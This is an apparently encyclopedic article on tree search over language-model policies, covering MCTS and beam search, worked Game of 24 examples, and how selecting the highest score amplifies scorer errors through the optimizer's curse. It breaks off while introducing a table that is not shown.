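# Tree search over a language-model policy, and how planning can amplify the model's errors

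## Policies, value estimates and the kinds of search

In tree search over a language-model policy, a language model proposes next steps of a solution, and a search algorithm decides which proposals to follow up, which to drop and when to stop. The approach comes from game-playing programs, and since 2023 researchers have applied it to mathematics, programming, logic and planning.

Such a search usually relies on a learned model to tell promising half-finished solutions from hopeless ones, and learned models make mistakes. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports gains of 10–40% over one-pass answering in areas where finished answers can be reliably tested. It also reports that more search can make the answers worse when the scores that guide it are only weakly related to correctness.

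### Text as a sequence of decisions

Tree search over text treats writing as a series of decisions. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) give the usual set-up in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*. The state $s_t$ is the question together with everything written so far, and an action $a_t$ is one step, such as a line of reasoning. The transition appends the step to the text, so $s_{t+1} = [s_t, a_t]$, which the search can compute exactly. When a step acts on something outside the text, such as a click on a web page, the search must instead carry out the action or predict its result. A learned predictor of the next state, and often of the reward, is called a dynamics model.

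*AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2023) describes a trade-off in choosing how long each search step should be. If each step is a whole sentence, the tree stays shallow, but there are too many possible sentences to list, so the search considers only the few it samples. If each step is a single token (a word or fragment of a word), the search can list its options, but the tree is much deeper.

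The policy is the language model used to propose steps. Given a state $s$, it assigns a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to each possible next step $a$, and the search samples candidate steps from these probabilities. A scorer is any model that rates finished or unfinished solutions during the search.

What a scorer of unfinished solutions ideally supplies is the value function. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, defined it for their program AlphaGo as the expected final outcome $z$ when a given policy $p$ chooses every later move:

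$$v^p(s) = \mathbb{E}[z \mid s,\ \text{later moves from } p]$$

If $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the value is the probability that the policy will reach a correct answer from this point. The value therefore depends on the policy as well as the text. A partial solution that a strong model would complete correctly nine times in ten may have a very low value for a weak one.

Computing this number exactly for a language model is impractical, so systems use a value estimate. One way to get an estimate is a rollout, in which the policy completes the solution from the given state and the result is checked, several times if time allows. A value network is a neural network that outputs the estimate directly. An outcome reward model scores complete solutions, while a process reward model (PRM) scores each intermediate step. A PRM's score is not necessarily a value estimate in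 the strict sense, since a step can be correct without helping to reach a solution. Using the policy itself as the scorer requires the least computation, and Huang and colleagues also tested search guided by the average log-probability that the model assigns to its own words.

An exact check, such as the rules of a game or a proof checker, tests success without relying on a learned estimate.

### One puzzle, four methods

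In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by basic arithmetic, using each once, to make 24. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used the game to test language models, and one of its examples is 4, 9, 10, 13. Each step replaces two of the numbers with one, so a solution takes three steps, such as 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. Suppose the policy proposes three opening steps and a scorer gives each a value estimate. These estimates are invented for illustration.

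| Opening step | Numbers left | Can they still make 24? | Value estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | yes | 0.6 |
| 10 − 9 = 1 | 1, 4, 13 | no | 0.7 |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | no | 0.2 |

In single sampling, the policy writes one solution from start to finish, with no scorer. If it opens with 4 + 9 = 13, no later step can make the solution correct. When Yao and colleagues ran GPT-4, then the strongest model available, on 100 of the harder puzzles, around 60% of its step-by-step attempts had already failed after the first step, and only 4% succeeded.

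Best-of-N samples N complete solutions independently and returns the one the scorer rates highest. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) applied it to school mathematics with a scorer they had trained to judge finished solutions. On the puzzle, some of a hundred samples will probably open with 13 − 9 = 4, and some of those will reach 24, but the scorer still has to pick one of them out. Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one generated solution is correct, whether or not the system can identify it. With 100 samples per puzzle, GPT-4's coverage was 49%. Taking the most frequent answer among the 100, without a scorer, solved 9%.

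Beam search extends several unfinished solutions in parallel and keeps only the highest-scoring ones after each step. With the estimates in the table, a beam of width one keeps 10 − 9 = 1 and permanently discards the winning move, 13 − 9 = 4. A beam of width two keeps both. At the next step, the winning move's continuation, which leaves 4 and 6, should score well, and the beam drops the dead end. Yao and colleagues used essentially this method on the puzzle, with GPT-4 rating each candidate "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". Width one solved 45% of the puzzles and width five solved 74%.

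Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) grows a tree through repeated simulations. Each simulation follows a path down from the starting state, adds a new state at the edge of the tree, estimates its value, and uses that estimate to update a running average for every step along the path. The rule for choosing a path favours steps with high averages and gives a bonus to steps that earlier simulations have rarely taken.

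On the puzzle, the first simulation might try 10 − 9 = 1 and record a score of 0.7. The second goes one step deeper, to 13 − 1 = 12, which leaves 4 and 12. These cannot make 24, so the scorer gives 0.1 and the branch's average drops to 0.4. The third simulation therefore tries 13 − 9 = 4, which scores 0.6. The fourth continues from there to 4 and 6, which scores 0.9 and raises that branch's average to 0.75. Later simulations concentrate on that branch. When the simulations run out, the system usually takes the step with the highest visit count, which is the number of simulations that have passed through it.

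Unlike beam search, MCTS can therefore return to a branch it neglected at first. Doing so uses part of the search budget, the amount of search allowed, measured in simulations, candidates or tokens. In the example, MCTS recovered only because the scorer was more accurate one step deeper. If the scorer had also overrated 4 and 12, the simulations would have concentrated on the wrong branch.

### From AlphaGo to language models

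The division into policy, scorer and search took its modern form in AlphaGo, which DeepMind built to play Go. A Go position has about 250 legal moves, and a game lasts about 150 moves, which makes far too many combinations to enumerate. Silver and colleagues reduced the tree's breadth with a policy network, trained on 30 million positions from human games, that narrowed the search to plausible moves. They reduced its depth with a value network that judged positions without playing them out. A single evaluation by the value network was nearly as accurate as rollouts with their strongest policy and used 15,000 times less computation.

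AlphaGo also ran quick rollouts and averaged their results with the value network's estimates. The version using this average won at least 95% of games against versions that used only one of the two, so the two kinds of estimate evidently had partly different errors. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 and won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained AlphaZero without human games. It started from random play, given only the rules, and used one network to output both move probabilities and a value. It lost none of 100 games against the chess program Stockfish, while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned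 Model*, introduced MuZero, which replaced the rules inside the search with a learned dynamics model and matched AlphaZero's strength at Go, chess and shogi.

In 2023 several groups used a language model as the policy in tree search. Tree of Thoughts, by Yao and colleagues, used the same model as both policy and scorer, without further training, and left MCTS to future work. They wrote that the model's ratings "only need to be approximately helpful for decision making". That is reasonable for a beam of width five on a three-step puzzle, but much less obvious for long searches with large budgets.

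*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) used MCTS in a system called RAP. A language model proposed actions, predicted the state each action would lead to, and supplied part of the reward, for instance through the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether a step was correct. On block-stacking puzzles that need two, four or six moves, RAP solved 64% on average, while ordinary step-by-step prompting failed almost completely. Using one model for all three roles avoids training separate models, but an error in how it represents the behavior of blocks can then affect the proposed actions, the predicted states and the reward at once.

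Feng and colleagues objected that scores obtained by prompting a language model are not always reliable, and that Tree of Thoughts and RAP searched shallow trees, at most 10 and 7 steps deep respectively. They instead trained a value network, as in AlphaZero, and searched to a depth of 64.

In board games such as Go, the rules determine every legal move, the position that follows and who has won. In text, only the next state is known exactly, and only when a step just adds words. The policy has to sample the possible steps, and a learned model has to judge the result unless an exact check exists.

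Tree search over a language model also has no opponent. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the language-model version of MCTS as a single-agent search. In a game tree, the opponent makes half the choices and looks for positions that are bad for the first player, so errors in the value estimates push the result both up and down, whereas in a reasoning tree every choice favours high estimates.

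Language models can also explore alternatives within their written reasoning, without an external algorithm to direct the search. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructs search trees from models' reasoning about a board game. In this kind of search, the model's reasoning determines which alternative it explores next, so there is no separate search budget or scorer to adjust.

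### Search errors and model errors

A search can return a bad answer because of a search error or a model error. These terms come from machine translation, where beam search was standard long before anyone applied it to reasoning. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) defines a search error as a failure to find the translation that the model scores highest, and a model error as a higher score for a worse translation. In tree search, a search error means that the search missed a good option that the scorer would have ranked first, and a model error means that the scorer or the simulator was wrong.

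Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, separated model errors from search errors by eliminating the search errors. Their translation model scored a sentence by its probability, which can only fall as words are added. A search can therefore abandon any partial translation that already scores below the best complete one found so far, which makes it feasible to find the true maximum. They tested this method on translating 2,169 English sentences into German. Beam search of width 10 missed the highest-scoring translation for 57.7% of the sentences, yet reached 30.3 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations. Exact search always found the highest-scoring translation, but its BLEU score was only 2.1. For 51.8% of the sentences, the highest-scoring translation was empty.

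The search errors had been masking a model error, and Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that such systems need "just the right amount of beam search errors". The model's error was largely in how it treated length. When they forced exact search to produce translations as long as the human ones, on the roughly half of the test set where this was practical, it scored 37.9, against 37.0 for beam search. Thorough search was therefore harmless, and even slightly useful, once the length constraint ruled out the model's worst mistake.

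In tree search, the two kinds of error overlap. When the beam of width one dropped 13 − 9 = 4, it made a search error, because the finished solution would have scored highest if the beam had reached it. But the cause was a wrong estimate for an unfinished solution. A practical test is to keep the scorer fixed and raise the search budget. If a wider beam finds the answer, the failure was a search error, whatever caused it. If the scorer gives a wrong finished solution a higher score than the right one, a wider beam cannot help, and may do harm by finding more wrong solutions that outscore the right one.

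### Three senses of error amplification

People who say that search "amplifies" a model's errors can mean three different things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

*Decline* is a fall in true performance as the search budget grows. *Neural Machine Translation* gives a clear example, with translation quality peaking at a beam width of 10 and falling at larger widths. Demonstrating decline requires testing several budgets with the same policy and scorer.

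*Shortfall* means that a search does worse than a simpler method with the same scorer and comparable compute. The search may still be improving as its budget grows, but too slowly to justify using it. Huang and colleagues ran MCTS and beam search with the same policy, Qwen3-32B, and the same PRM on AIME24, a set of competition problems. MCTS solved 16.00% and beam search 33.33%, although MCTS used nearly twice as many tokens. AIME24 has only thirty problems, so the gap is about five problems. It also doesn't show that MCTS is worse in general, because with a smaller policy, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, on the larger MATH-500 set, MCTS solved 63.00% and beam search 59.33%, again with MCTS using about twice as many tokens.

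*Inflation* is a rise in the system's own estimate of success while true performance stays the same or drops. For example, as a search on the 24 puzzle compares more dead ends like 10 − 9 = 1, the highest estimate among them may rise from 0.7 to 0.9, though none of them can make 24. Exact search in translation showed inflation and decline together, since it always returned a score at least as high as beam search did. Inflation without decline is easier to miss because accuracy stays flat as the budget grows. It shows up only when someone plots the system's estimates beside the results of an exact check.

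## How Monte Carlo tree search runs over a language model

Monte Carlo tree search spends its budget one simulation at a time. The rule that sends each simulation down one branch or another also determines how much harm a wrong value estimate can do. Each node of the tree is a state, and each edge is a step. For every step $a$ that leads out of a state $s$, the search stores three numbers:

- $N(s,a)$, the visit count.
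- $Q(s,a)$, the average of the value estimates from all simulations that passed through the step.
- $P(s,a)$, the prior, which is the probability that the policy gives the step before any search.

### The four stages of a simulation

*Selection* starts at the root, the state from which the system has to choose its next step. At each node, the search uses the three stored numbers to score every step and follows the one with the highest score. It repeats this until it reaches a leaf, a node with no steps leading out of it yet.

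*Expansion* adds those steps. The policy samples $w$ continuations of the text, and each becomes a new edge with a visit count of 0. In MuZero, Schrittwieser and colleagues also set the value of each new edge to 0. RAP instead gives an unvisited step a provisional value from a signal that takes little compute, such as the model's own rating of the step. Hao and colleagues considered this provisional value crucial because they could run so few simulations.

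*Evaluation* gives the leaf a score. A value network does this immediately, while a rollout takes longer because the policy has to finish the solution. In RAP's rollouts, the model generates several candidates at each step and continues with the one with the highest immediate reward, leaving out rewards that take a lot of computation. If the leaf is already a finished solution, an exact check or an outcome reward model can grade it. Random rollouts from the same state vary, and their average approaches the policy's true success rate if the grading is accurate. A value network normally gives the same text the same score every time, so repeating the evaluation doesn't reduce its error.

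*Backup* carries the result to the root. For every step on the path, the search updates the average and then the count:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \frac{N(s,a)\,Q(s,a) + G}{N(s,a)+1}, \qquad N(s,a) \leftarrow N(s,a)+1$$

Here $G$ is the result of this simulation. If a step has two visits with an average of 0.6 and the third simulation returns 0.9, the new average is 0.7. In most reasoning tasks only the finished answer earns a reward, so $G$ is the leaf's value estimate. If individual steps also earn rewards, $G$ includes the rewards further down the path as well.

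Some systems use an alternative to the plain average. In their survey, Wei and colleagues list averages or sums as typical for mathematics, the maximum for code that can be run against tests, and the minimum for questions that depend on retrieved documents, where one bad step spoils the whole line of reasoning. The maximum suits code because a program that passes a good test suite is a success even if its siblings failed. The maximum is riskier with a learned scorer, because a single overrated descendant sets the value of the whole branch.

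### How the search picks a path

Two formulas for the selection score are in common use. The older is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees", which RAP uses:

$$\text{UCT}(s,a) = Q(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

$N(s)$ is the number of visits to the state itself, and $c$ is the exploration constant, which sets the weight of the second term, a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus shrinks as a step collects visits and grows slowly as the search visits other steps from the same state. It is infinite for a step with no visits, so plain UCT tries every step once before repeating any. This is harmless with five legal moves, but with fifty sampled sentences it can use up the entire budget.

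AlphaZero and MuZero use PUCT, or "predictor UCT", which brings in the policy:

$$\text{PUCT}(s,a) = Q(s,a) + U(s,a), \qquad U(s,a) = \frac{c\,\sqrt{N(s)}}{N(s,a)+1}\,P(s,a)$$

Here $U(s,a)$ is the bonus, and $N(s)$ is the sum of the visit counts of all the steps out of $s$. The prior multiplies the bonus, and the 1 in the denominator keeps the bonus finite for a step with no visits. With $c = 1$ and 100 visits to the state, an untried step with a prior of 0.1 has a bonus of 1.0. If the step already had nine visits, its bonus would be 0.1. The search can therefore take a long time to try a step with a low prior, and if the budget is small it may never try it.

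In MuZero, $c$ grows with the number of visits, but only from 1.25 to about 1.29 after 800 simulations. The scale of the values matters more, because $Q$ and the bonus must be comparable in size for their sum to be meaningful. MuZero rescales $Q$ to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values found so far in the tree. The scale also determines what a starting value of 0 means. If values run from 0 to 1, starting an untried step at 0 treats it as a certain failure until the bonus outweighs that assumption. Feng and colleagues trained their value network with −1 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right one, so 0 means even odds.

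### From visit counts to a decision

When the budget runs out, an AlphaZero-style search takes the most visited step from the root. The new state becomes the root, and the process repeats until the solution is complete. During training, when variety is useful, a system may instead sample a step with probability proportional to $N(s,a)^{1/T}$. A high temperature $T$ makes the probabilities more even, and a low one concentrates them on the most visited step.

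The search returns the step with the most visits rather than the highest average because an average can rest on one or two estimates, while a step gets many visits only by scoring well in selection repeatedly. However, if the search finds a better step late, that step must still overtake the leader's visit count before the search will return it.

Some language-model systems skip this safeguard. Hao and colleagues describe three ways to choose a final solution from the tree: follow the actions with the highest $Q$ from the root, take the most visited leaf, or take the path from the simulation that earned the highest reward. They found that the last often worked best. That makes sense when the reward is close to a test of success, as in their block-stacking puzzles, where a plan that appears to meet every goal condition earns a very large reward. With a less reliable scorer, this method returns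 a bad path whenever the scorer overrates one enough that it outscores the good ones.

### Steps that nobody can list

Over text, the tree contains only the steps that the policy sampled. Feng and colleagues' system does not add steps to a node after expanding it, so no amount of simulation below that node can recover a step that the sample missed. If the policy writes the right step with probability 0.1, six independent samples miss it 53% of the time, twenty miss it 12% of the time, and fifty miss it 0.5% of the time.

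Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021), in *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces*, tested how much performance MuZero loses when it searches only a sample of the possible moves instead of all of them. They trained versions for Go that considered 15, 25, 50 or 100 sampled moves at each node, out of 362. The version with 50 came close to the strength of one that considered them all. In the video game Ms. Pacman, which has 18 actions, two samples were too few for efficient learning but three were nearly enough. They ran each experiment once, so small differences mean little. The results probably also overstate how well sampling would work for text, because MuZero trains its policy on the outcomes of its own searches, which soon makes good moves likely to be sampled.

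Sampling raises a second problem, which is what to use as the prior. The obvious approach is to take the policy's probabilities for the sampled steps and rescale them to sum to 1. But this counts the policy's preference twice, since a likely step is more likely both to enter the tree and to attract visits once there. Hubert and colleagues proposed a prior that corrects for the sampling:

$$\hat\pi(a \mid s) \propto \frac{\hat\beta(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)}\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

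where $\beta$ is the distribution from which the search draws its samples and $\hat\beta$ is the share of the samples that turned out to be $a$. If the search samples directly from the policy, $\beta$ equals $\pi$, the two cancel, and the prior is just $\hat\beta$. A move that came up six times in ten gets 0.6. Whole sentences rarely come up twice in exactly the same words, so over text the corrected prior would be nearly uniform, and the policy would have its say only through what it proposed. In their control experiments the corrected prior was much more robust than the uncorrected one.

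Another defect of raw sentence probabilities is that they shrink with length, because a sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If every token has probability 0.9, a 20-token step has probability 0.12 and a 40-token step has probability 0.015. A search that used these numbers unadjusted would treat the longer step as eight times less promising.

Shi, Fang and Chen (2025), in *Monte Carlo Planning with Large Language Model for Text-Based Game Agents*, avoided both difficulties by working on text adventure games for which the benchmark supplies a list of valid commands. They numbered the commands, prompted GPT-3.5 for the number of the best one, and recorded the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at that position. Any command missing from the 20 got a log-probability of −10. They then converted the log-probabilities into priors with a softmax at temperature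 5, which turns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into 0.39, 0.34 and 0.27. A missing command keeps about a seventh of the weight of a command with probability 1. This flattening gives the search more chances to correct a bad preference in the policy, but it also makes the policy less able to counteract a bad value estimate.

### Cost, depth and branching

In MuZero, a simulation needs at most one call to the dynamics model and one to the network that outputs policy and value. MuZero runs 800 simulations for each move in board games. Expanding a node over text, by contrast, means generating $w$ candidate steps token by token. With six candidates of 30 tokens each, one expansion requires generating 180 tokens, before any scoring.

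Scoring candidate steps can take longer than generating them. In one timing test on the Game of 24, Feng and colleagues needed 0.165 seconds to generate 20 candidate steps and 1.03 seconds to score them with a separate value model, which had to reprocess the preceding text. When the policy and value model shared one network and reused its stored computations, scoring took 0.122 seconds. Accuracy stayed about the same, at 64.1% against 63.3%, although the shared model wrote more invalid answers.

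These computational demands keep language-model searches small. For mathematics, Wei and colleagues give typical settings of 16 to 128 rollouts, a depth of 8 to 20 steps and an exploration constant between 1 and 4. A tree with $w$ options per node and depth $d$ has $w^d$ complete paths. With six options and eight steps, that is about 1.7 million paths, so even 128 rollouts explore only a tiny part of the tree.

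Longer steps reduce $d$ but increase the number of possible steps at each node. They also give the scorer fewer chances to catch a mistake before the policy builds on it. At the extreme, some systems make every node a complete solution and every edge a rewrite. Depth is then the number of revisions, and the scorer never has to judge an unfinished solution.

### Two early designs and their results

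RAP combined UCT with a language model that also predicted the result of each step. On the block-stacking puzzles, Hao and colleagues could list the legal moves, so they didn't need to sample them. With LLaMA-33B, 10 simulations solved 86% of the four-move puzzles and 26% of the six-move ones. Twenty simulations raised these to 88% and 42%. More search helped on the longer problems, but the reward was unusually informative, because part of it counted how many of the goal's conditions the predicted arrangement of the blocks met. When Hao and colleagues removed this hand-written component and left only the model's probability for each move, success in their comparison fell from 88% to 46%. With the model's judgement of its own steps as the only reward, it was 14%.

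Nobody can write such a goal test for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. RAP solved 40.0% of them with one simulation and 48.6% with ten. The same model solved 29.4% with a single chain of reasoning and 46.8% by taking the most frequent answer among ten chains. RAP's advantage over voting is under two percentage points, and even this comparison favors RAP, because each simulation generates and scores several candidates at each new step, while each chain is a single pass. Voting over the answers from all ten simulations raised RAP's score to 51.6%. On PrOntoQA, where the model has to prove or refute a statement from a list of rules, RAP with 20 simulations produced a correct proof for 78.8% of problems, compared with 64.8% for a single chain.

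TS-LLM, the AlphaZero-like system of Feng and colleagues, uses PUCT and a trained value network. For the three reasoning tasks, they fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B as the policy. They then sampled solutions from it, marked each right or wrong, and trained a second copy of the model to predict that mark from every intermediate step. They also reported results for sampling with a roughly similar number of tokens, which earlier work on tree search had tended to omit. In the table, "scored sampling" means adding up an outcome reward model's scores for each distinct answer and returning the answer with the highest total. For chess, it means returning the best-scoring candidate.

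| Task | Width / maximum depth | Single greedy answer | AlphaZero-style MCTS (tokens) | Scored sampling (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 6 / 8 | 41.4% | 51.9% (561) | 52.3% (500) |
| Game of 24 | 20 / 4 | 12.7% | 63.3% (412) | 50.6% (684) |
| PrOntoQA | 6 / 15 | 48.8% | 99.4% (190) | 83.2% (273) |
| Chess endgames | 5 / 50 | 58.1% | 96.9% (797) | 73.8% (782) |

The search did no better than sampling on school mathematics. It did much better on other tasks, though not always because of MCTS. Taking the step with the highest value estimate, with no simulations, scored 52.5% on GSM8K and 64.8% on the Game of 24, so the value network accounts for the whole improvement on these shallow trees. In chess endgames, however, the same greedy method won 67.8% of games and MCTS won 96.9%, which is good evidence that backing up values from deeper in the tree helps when a win takes many moves.

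In a fifth task, the search chose individual tokens, to a depth of 64, to produce text that would score highly under a learned model of human preferences. MCTS raised the average reward from 0.32 to 2.22. But this reward was the same kind of learned score, so the result does not show whether people would have preferred the text.

A wider search helped where the first step was hard to find. On the Game of 24, going from 6 to 20 to 50 candidates per node raised the accuracy of AlphaZero-style MCTS from 41.6% to 63.3% to 74.5%. On GSM8K, going from 6 to 10 left accuracy unchanged and increased token use from 561 to 824.

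TS-LLM used only five simulations per step on the reasoning tasks and ten on the other two. With 20 candidates and five simulations, at least 15 candidates at the first step get no visit. In the chess endgames, Feng and colleagues also set the exploration constant to 0, which removes the prior from the selection rule, so the search follows the highest averages. These settings were enough for large gains, but the results give little evidence of how the same scorers would behave under hundreds of simulations.

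### A budget of 40 and a budget of 100

Suppose the search can choose among three steps at the root, and the scorer returns the same number each time a simulation passes through a given step.

| Step | Prior | Scorer's estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The scorer's values for A and B are accurate, but its value for C is badly wrong. The policy correctly assigns C a low probability. The search uses PUCT with $c = 1$, gives unvisited steps an initial value of 0, and breaks the tie on the first simulation in favor of the highest prior. The formula alone then determines the visit counts.

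| Simulations | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C | Step returned | Its true value | Average estimate at the root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 | A | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 12 | 8 | 0 | A | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 40 | 23 | 17 | 0 | A | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 44 | 25 | 18 | 1 | A | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 25 | 18 | 7 | A | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 69 | 25 | 18 | 26 | C | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 25 | 18 | 57 | C | 0.10 | 0.68 |
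| 200 | 27 | 18 | 155 | C | 0.10 | 0.74 |

The scorer's mistake has no effect during the first 43 simulations because the search doesn't visit C, so C is not scored. C's total is just its bonus, $0.1\sqrt{N(s)}$. After 43 simulations that bonus is 0.656, while A's total has fallen to 0.651 and B's to 0.654, so the 44th simulation goes to C. The scorer returns 0.80, which raises C's total to 1.13, and every later simulation, up to the 100th, also goes to C. C ties with A in visits after 68 simulations and leads from the 69th.

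A developer who tested this system with 40 simulations would see it choose a sound step, though not quite the best one. With 100 simulations, it chooses a step that fails nine times in ten, even though its average estimate has risen from 0.52 to 0.68.

A system that returned the step with the highest average would pick C from the 44th simulation on, after visiting it once. Choosing by visit count delays this mistake by only 25 simulations.

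The prior protects the search only in combination with the other settings. Raising the exploration constant to 3 brings C's first visit forward to the 16th simulation. Starting unvisited steps at 0.5 instead of 0 brings it forward to the ninth or tenth. With equal priors, which is roughly what the corrected formula gives for sentences that were each sampled once, the search tries C by the eighth simulation and prefers it by the twelfth. UCT, which has no prior, would try C within the first three simulations and give it more than half of the first 40. Halving C's prior to 0.05 and adding the difference to B's delays C's first visit to roughly the 150th simulation. Because the bonus grows with the square root of the visits, a modest cut in the prior causes a long delay, but PUCT eventually tries any step with a prior above zero.

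The delay is harmful when the policy is wrong. If the scorer had correctly rated C at 0.10, the same search would favor A at first because of A's prior, and would switch to B, the better step, only at around the 150th simulation. In both cases, the selection rule gives more weight to the scorer's ratings and less to the policy's priors as the budget grows. Whether this improves the search depends on which of the two is right about the steps where they disagree.

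Averaging in the backup does not reveal that C is overvalued. Every one of the 57 visits returns the same mistaken estimate of 0.80, so the average is also 0.80. Averaging removes errors that differ from visit to visit and point in different directions. If each visit to C instead ran a fresh rollout and an exact check graded the result, about one in ten rollouts would succeed and the average would settle near 0.10.

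MCTS converges on the optimal choice as the number of simulations grows, as Schrittwieser and colleagues mention, but that guarantee is relative to the values the simulations return. If those values are systematically wrong, the search converges on the step the scorer rates highest. The example also leaves out that the highest of several imperfect estimates tends to be too high, which makes a candidate like C more likely to appear as the tree gets wider.

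A real search could do better than this example, because later visits to C would normally reach new states further down the branch, where the scorer might give lower estimates. Suppose it returned 0.80 on the first visit and the true 0.10 on every visit after that. C's average would drop to 0.45 and then to 0.33, the search would abandon C after three visits, and a budget of 100 would still return A. The harm therefore depends on whether the scorer's error persists down the branch. An arithmetic slip that makes the next line absurd is likely to lower the estimates within a step or two, but a false assumption that every later line is consistent with can keep them high all the way to a wrong answer.

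## Why choosing the highest score favours overrated candidates

In the three-step example, one overrated step eventually captured most of the search. Such steps are more common among the winners of a search than among its candidates, because a large scoring error in a candidate's favor is one way to come first. To see how much this matters, write the score of candidate $i$ as

$$R_i = \mu_i + \varepsilon_i$$

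where $\mu_i$ is the candidate's true quality and $\varepsilon_i$ is the scorer's error. A scorer is unbiased if its errors average zero. An unbiased score is right on average for a candidate that someone picks in advance. For a candidate that wins because of its score, it is too high on average.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces the simplest example from the 2006 article that introduced the name. Three options each have a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so someone who always takes the top option expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. The gap is 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten. The same calculation gives 2.51 for 100 options and 3.24 for 1,000.

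The proof that the gap is never negative on average takes one line. Let $s$ be the option with the highest score and $b$ the option that is truly best:

$$R_s - \mu_s \;\ge\; R_s - \mu_b \;\ge\; R_b - \mu_b$$

The first inequality holds because $\mu_b$ is at least as large as $\mu_s$, and the second because $R_s$ is at least as large as $R_b$. The scores don't affect which option is truly best, so the error $R_b - \mu_b$ averages zero, and the overestimation on the left must average zero or more. This doesn't require the errors to be Gaussian, equal in size or independent.

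Overestimation shrinks when the options differ clearly. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, recalculated it for three options with true values of $-d$, 0 and $d$. When $d$ equals one standard deviation of the error, the top estimate is too high by 0.54 on average and belongs to the best option 73% of the time. At two standard deviations, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. Overestimation is therefore greatest when the options are nearly equal, which is also when a wrong choice loses the least value. In the example with three identical options, every choice is equally good, so the only effect is an inflated estimate.

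Errors that all the candidates share don't affect which one is chosen. If a scorer overrates every solution to a geometry problem by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. A scorer's overall agreement with the truth can therefore be a misleading guide to how well it chooses. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives the example of four answers to one prompt, the best of which has a quality of 0.90. If the judge gives all four its top mark, the system picks at random and gets an average quality of 0.74, however well the judge separates easy prompts from hard ones.

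Requiring a minimum score also favours overrated candidates, even when there is only one candidate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the example of a change that makes a system worse by $e$, where the measurement error has a standard deviation of $e$. If the system accepts the change only when it measures an improvement, the accepted measurements are too high by about $1.53e$ on average, so the harmful change looks like a gain of about half of $e$. A search that drops every step below a minimum score favours overrated steps in the same way.

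In a sequence of decisions, the overestimates can feed on one another. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, analyzed this in Q-learning, a method that learns the value of each action by trial. Each update uses the highest estimate at the next state:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. If $n$ actions are equally good and the errors are spread evenly between $-e$ and $e$, the maximum is too high by $e(n-1)/(n+1)$ on average. With five actions and $e = 0.1$, that is 0.067. The update stores this inflated value, and the update one step earlier takes a maximum over similarly inflated values. In a simulated navigation task, Thrun and Schwartz often saw one type of network learn values that exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although the largest possible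 reward was 1. They expected less trouble in games, where only a few moves are usually good. A tree search that backs up the maximum also takes a maximum over estimated values at every level of the tree.

### A limit on the size of the pool

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, used the same idea to calculate when a beam search should stop widening. In their model, exactly one of $n$ candidates is correct. It is better than the others by a gap $\Delta$, and every score has an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation $\sigma$.

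The wrong candidates get a bonus because there are many of them. The chance that one Gaussian error exceeds $t\sigma$ is roughly $e^{-t^2/2}$, so among $n-1$ errors about $(n-1)e^{-t^2/2}$ exceed it. This number falls to one when $t = \sqrt{2\log(n-1)}$, where log is the natural logarithm. The best wrong score therefore sits above the wrong candidates' true quality by about

$$B \approx \sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}$$

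The correct candidate has only one draw, so its score gets no bonus on average. The bonus is smaller than the gap as long as $\Delta > \sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}$, and solving for $n$ gives the largest useful pool:

$$\hat n = 1 + \exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

In the experiments, each of $k$ beams produced $k$ continuations, so a beam width of $k$ gave a pool of $k^2$ continuations. The last column of the table uses the exact expected maximum of Gaussian errors instead of the approximate bonus.

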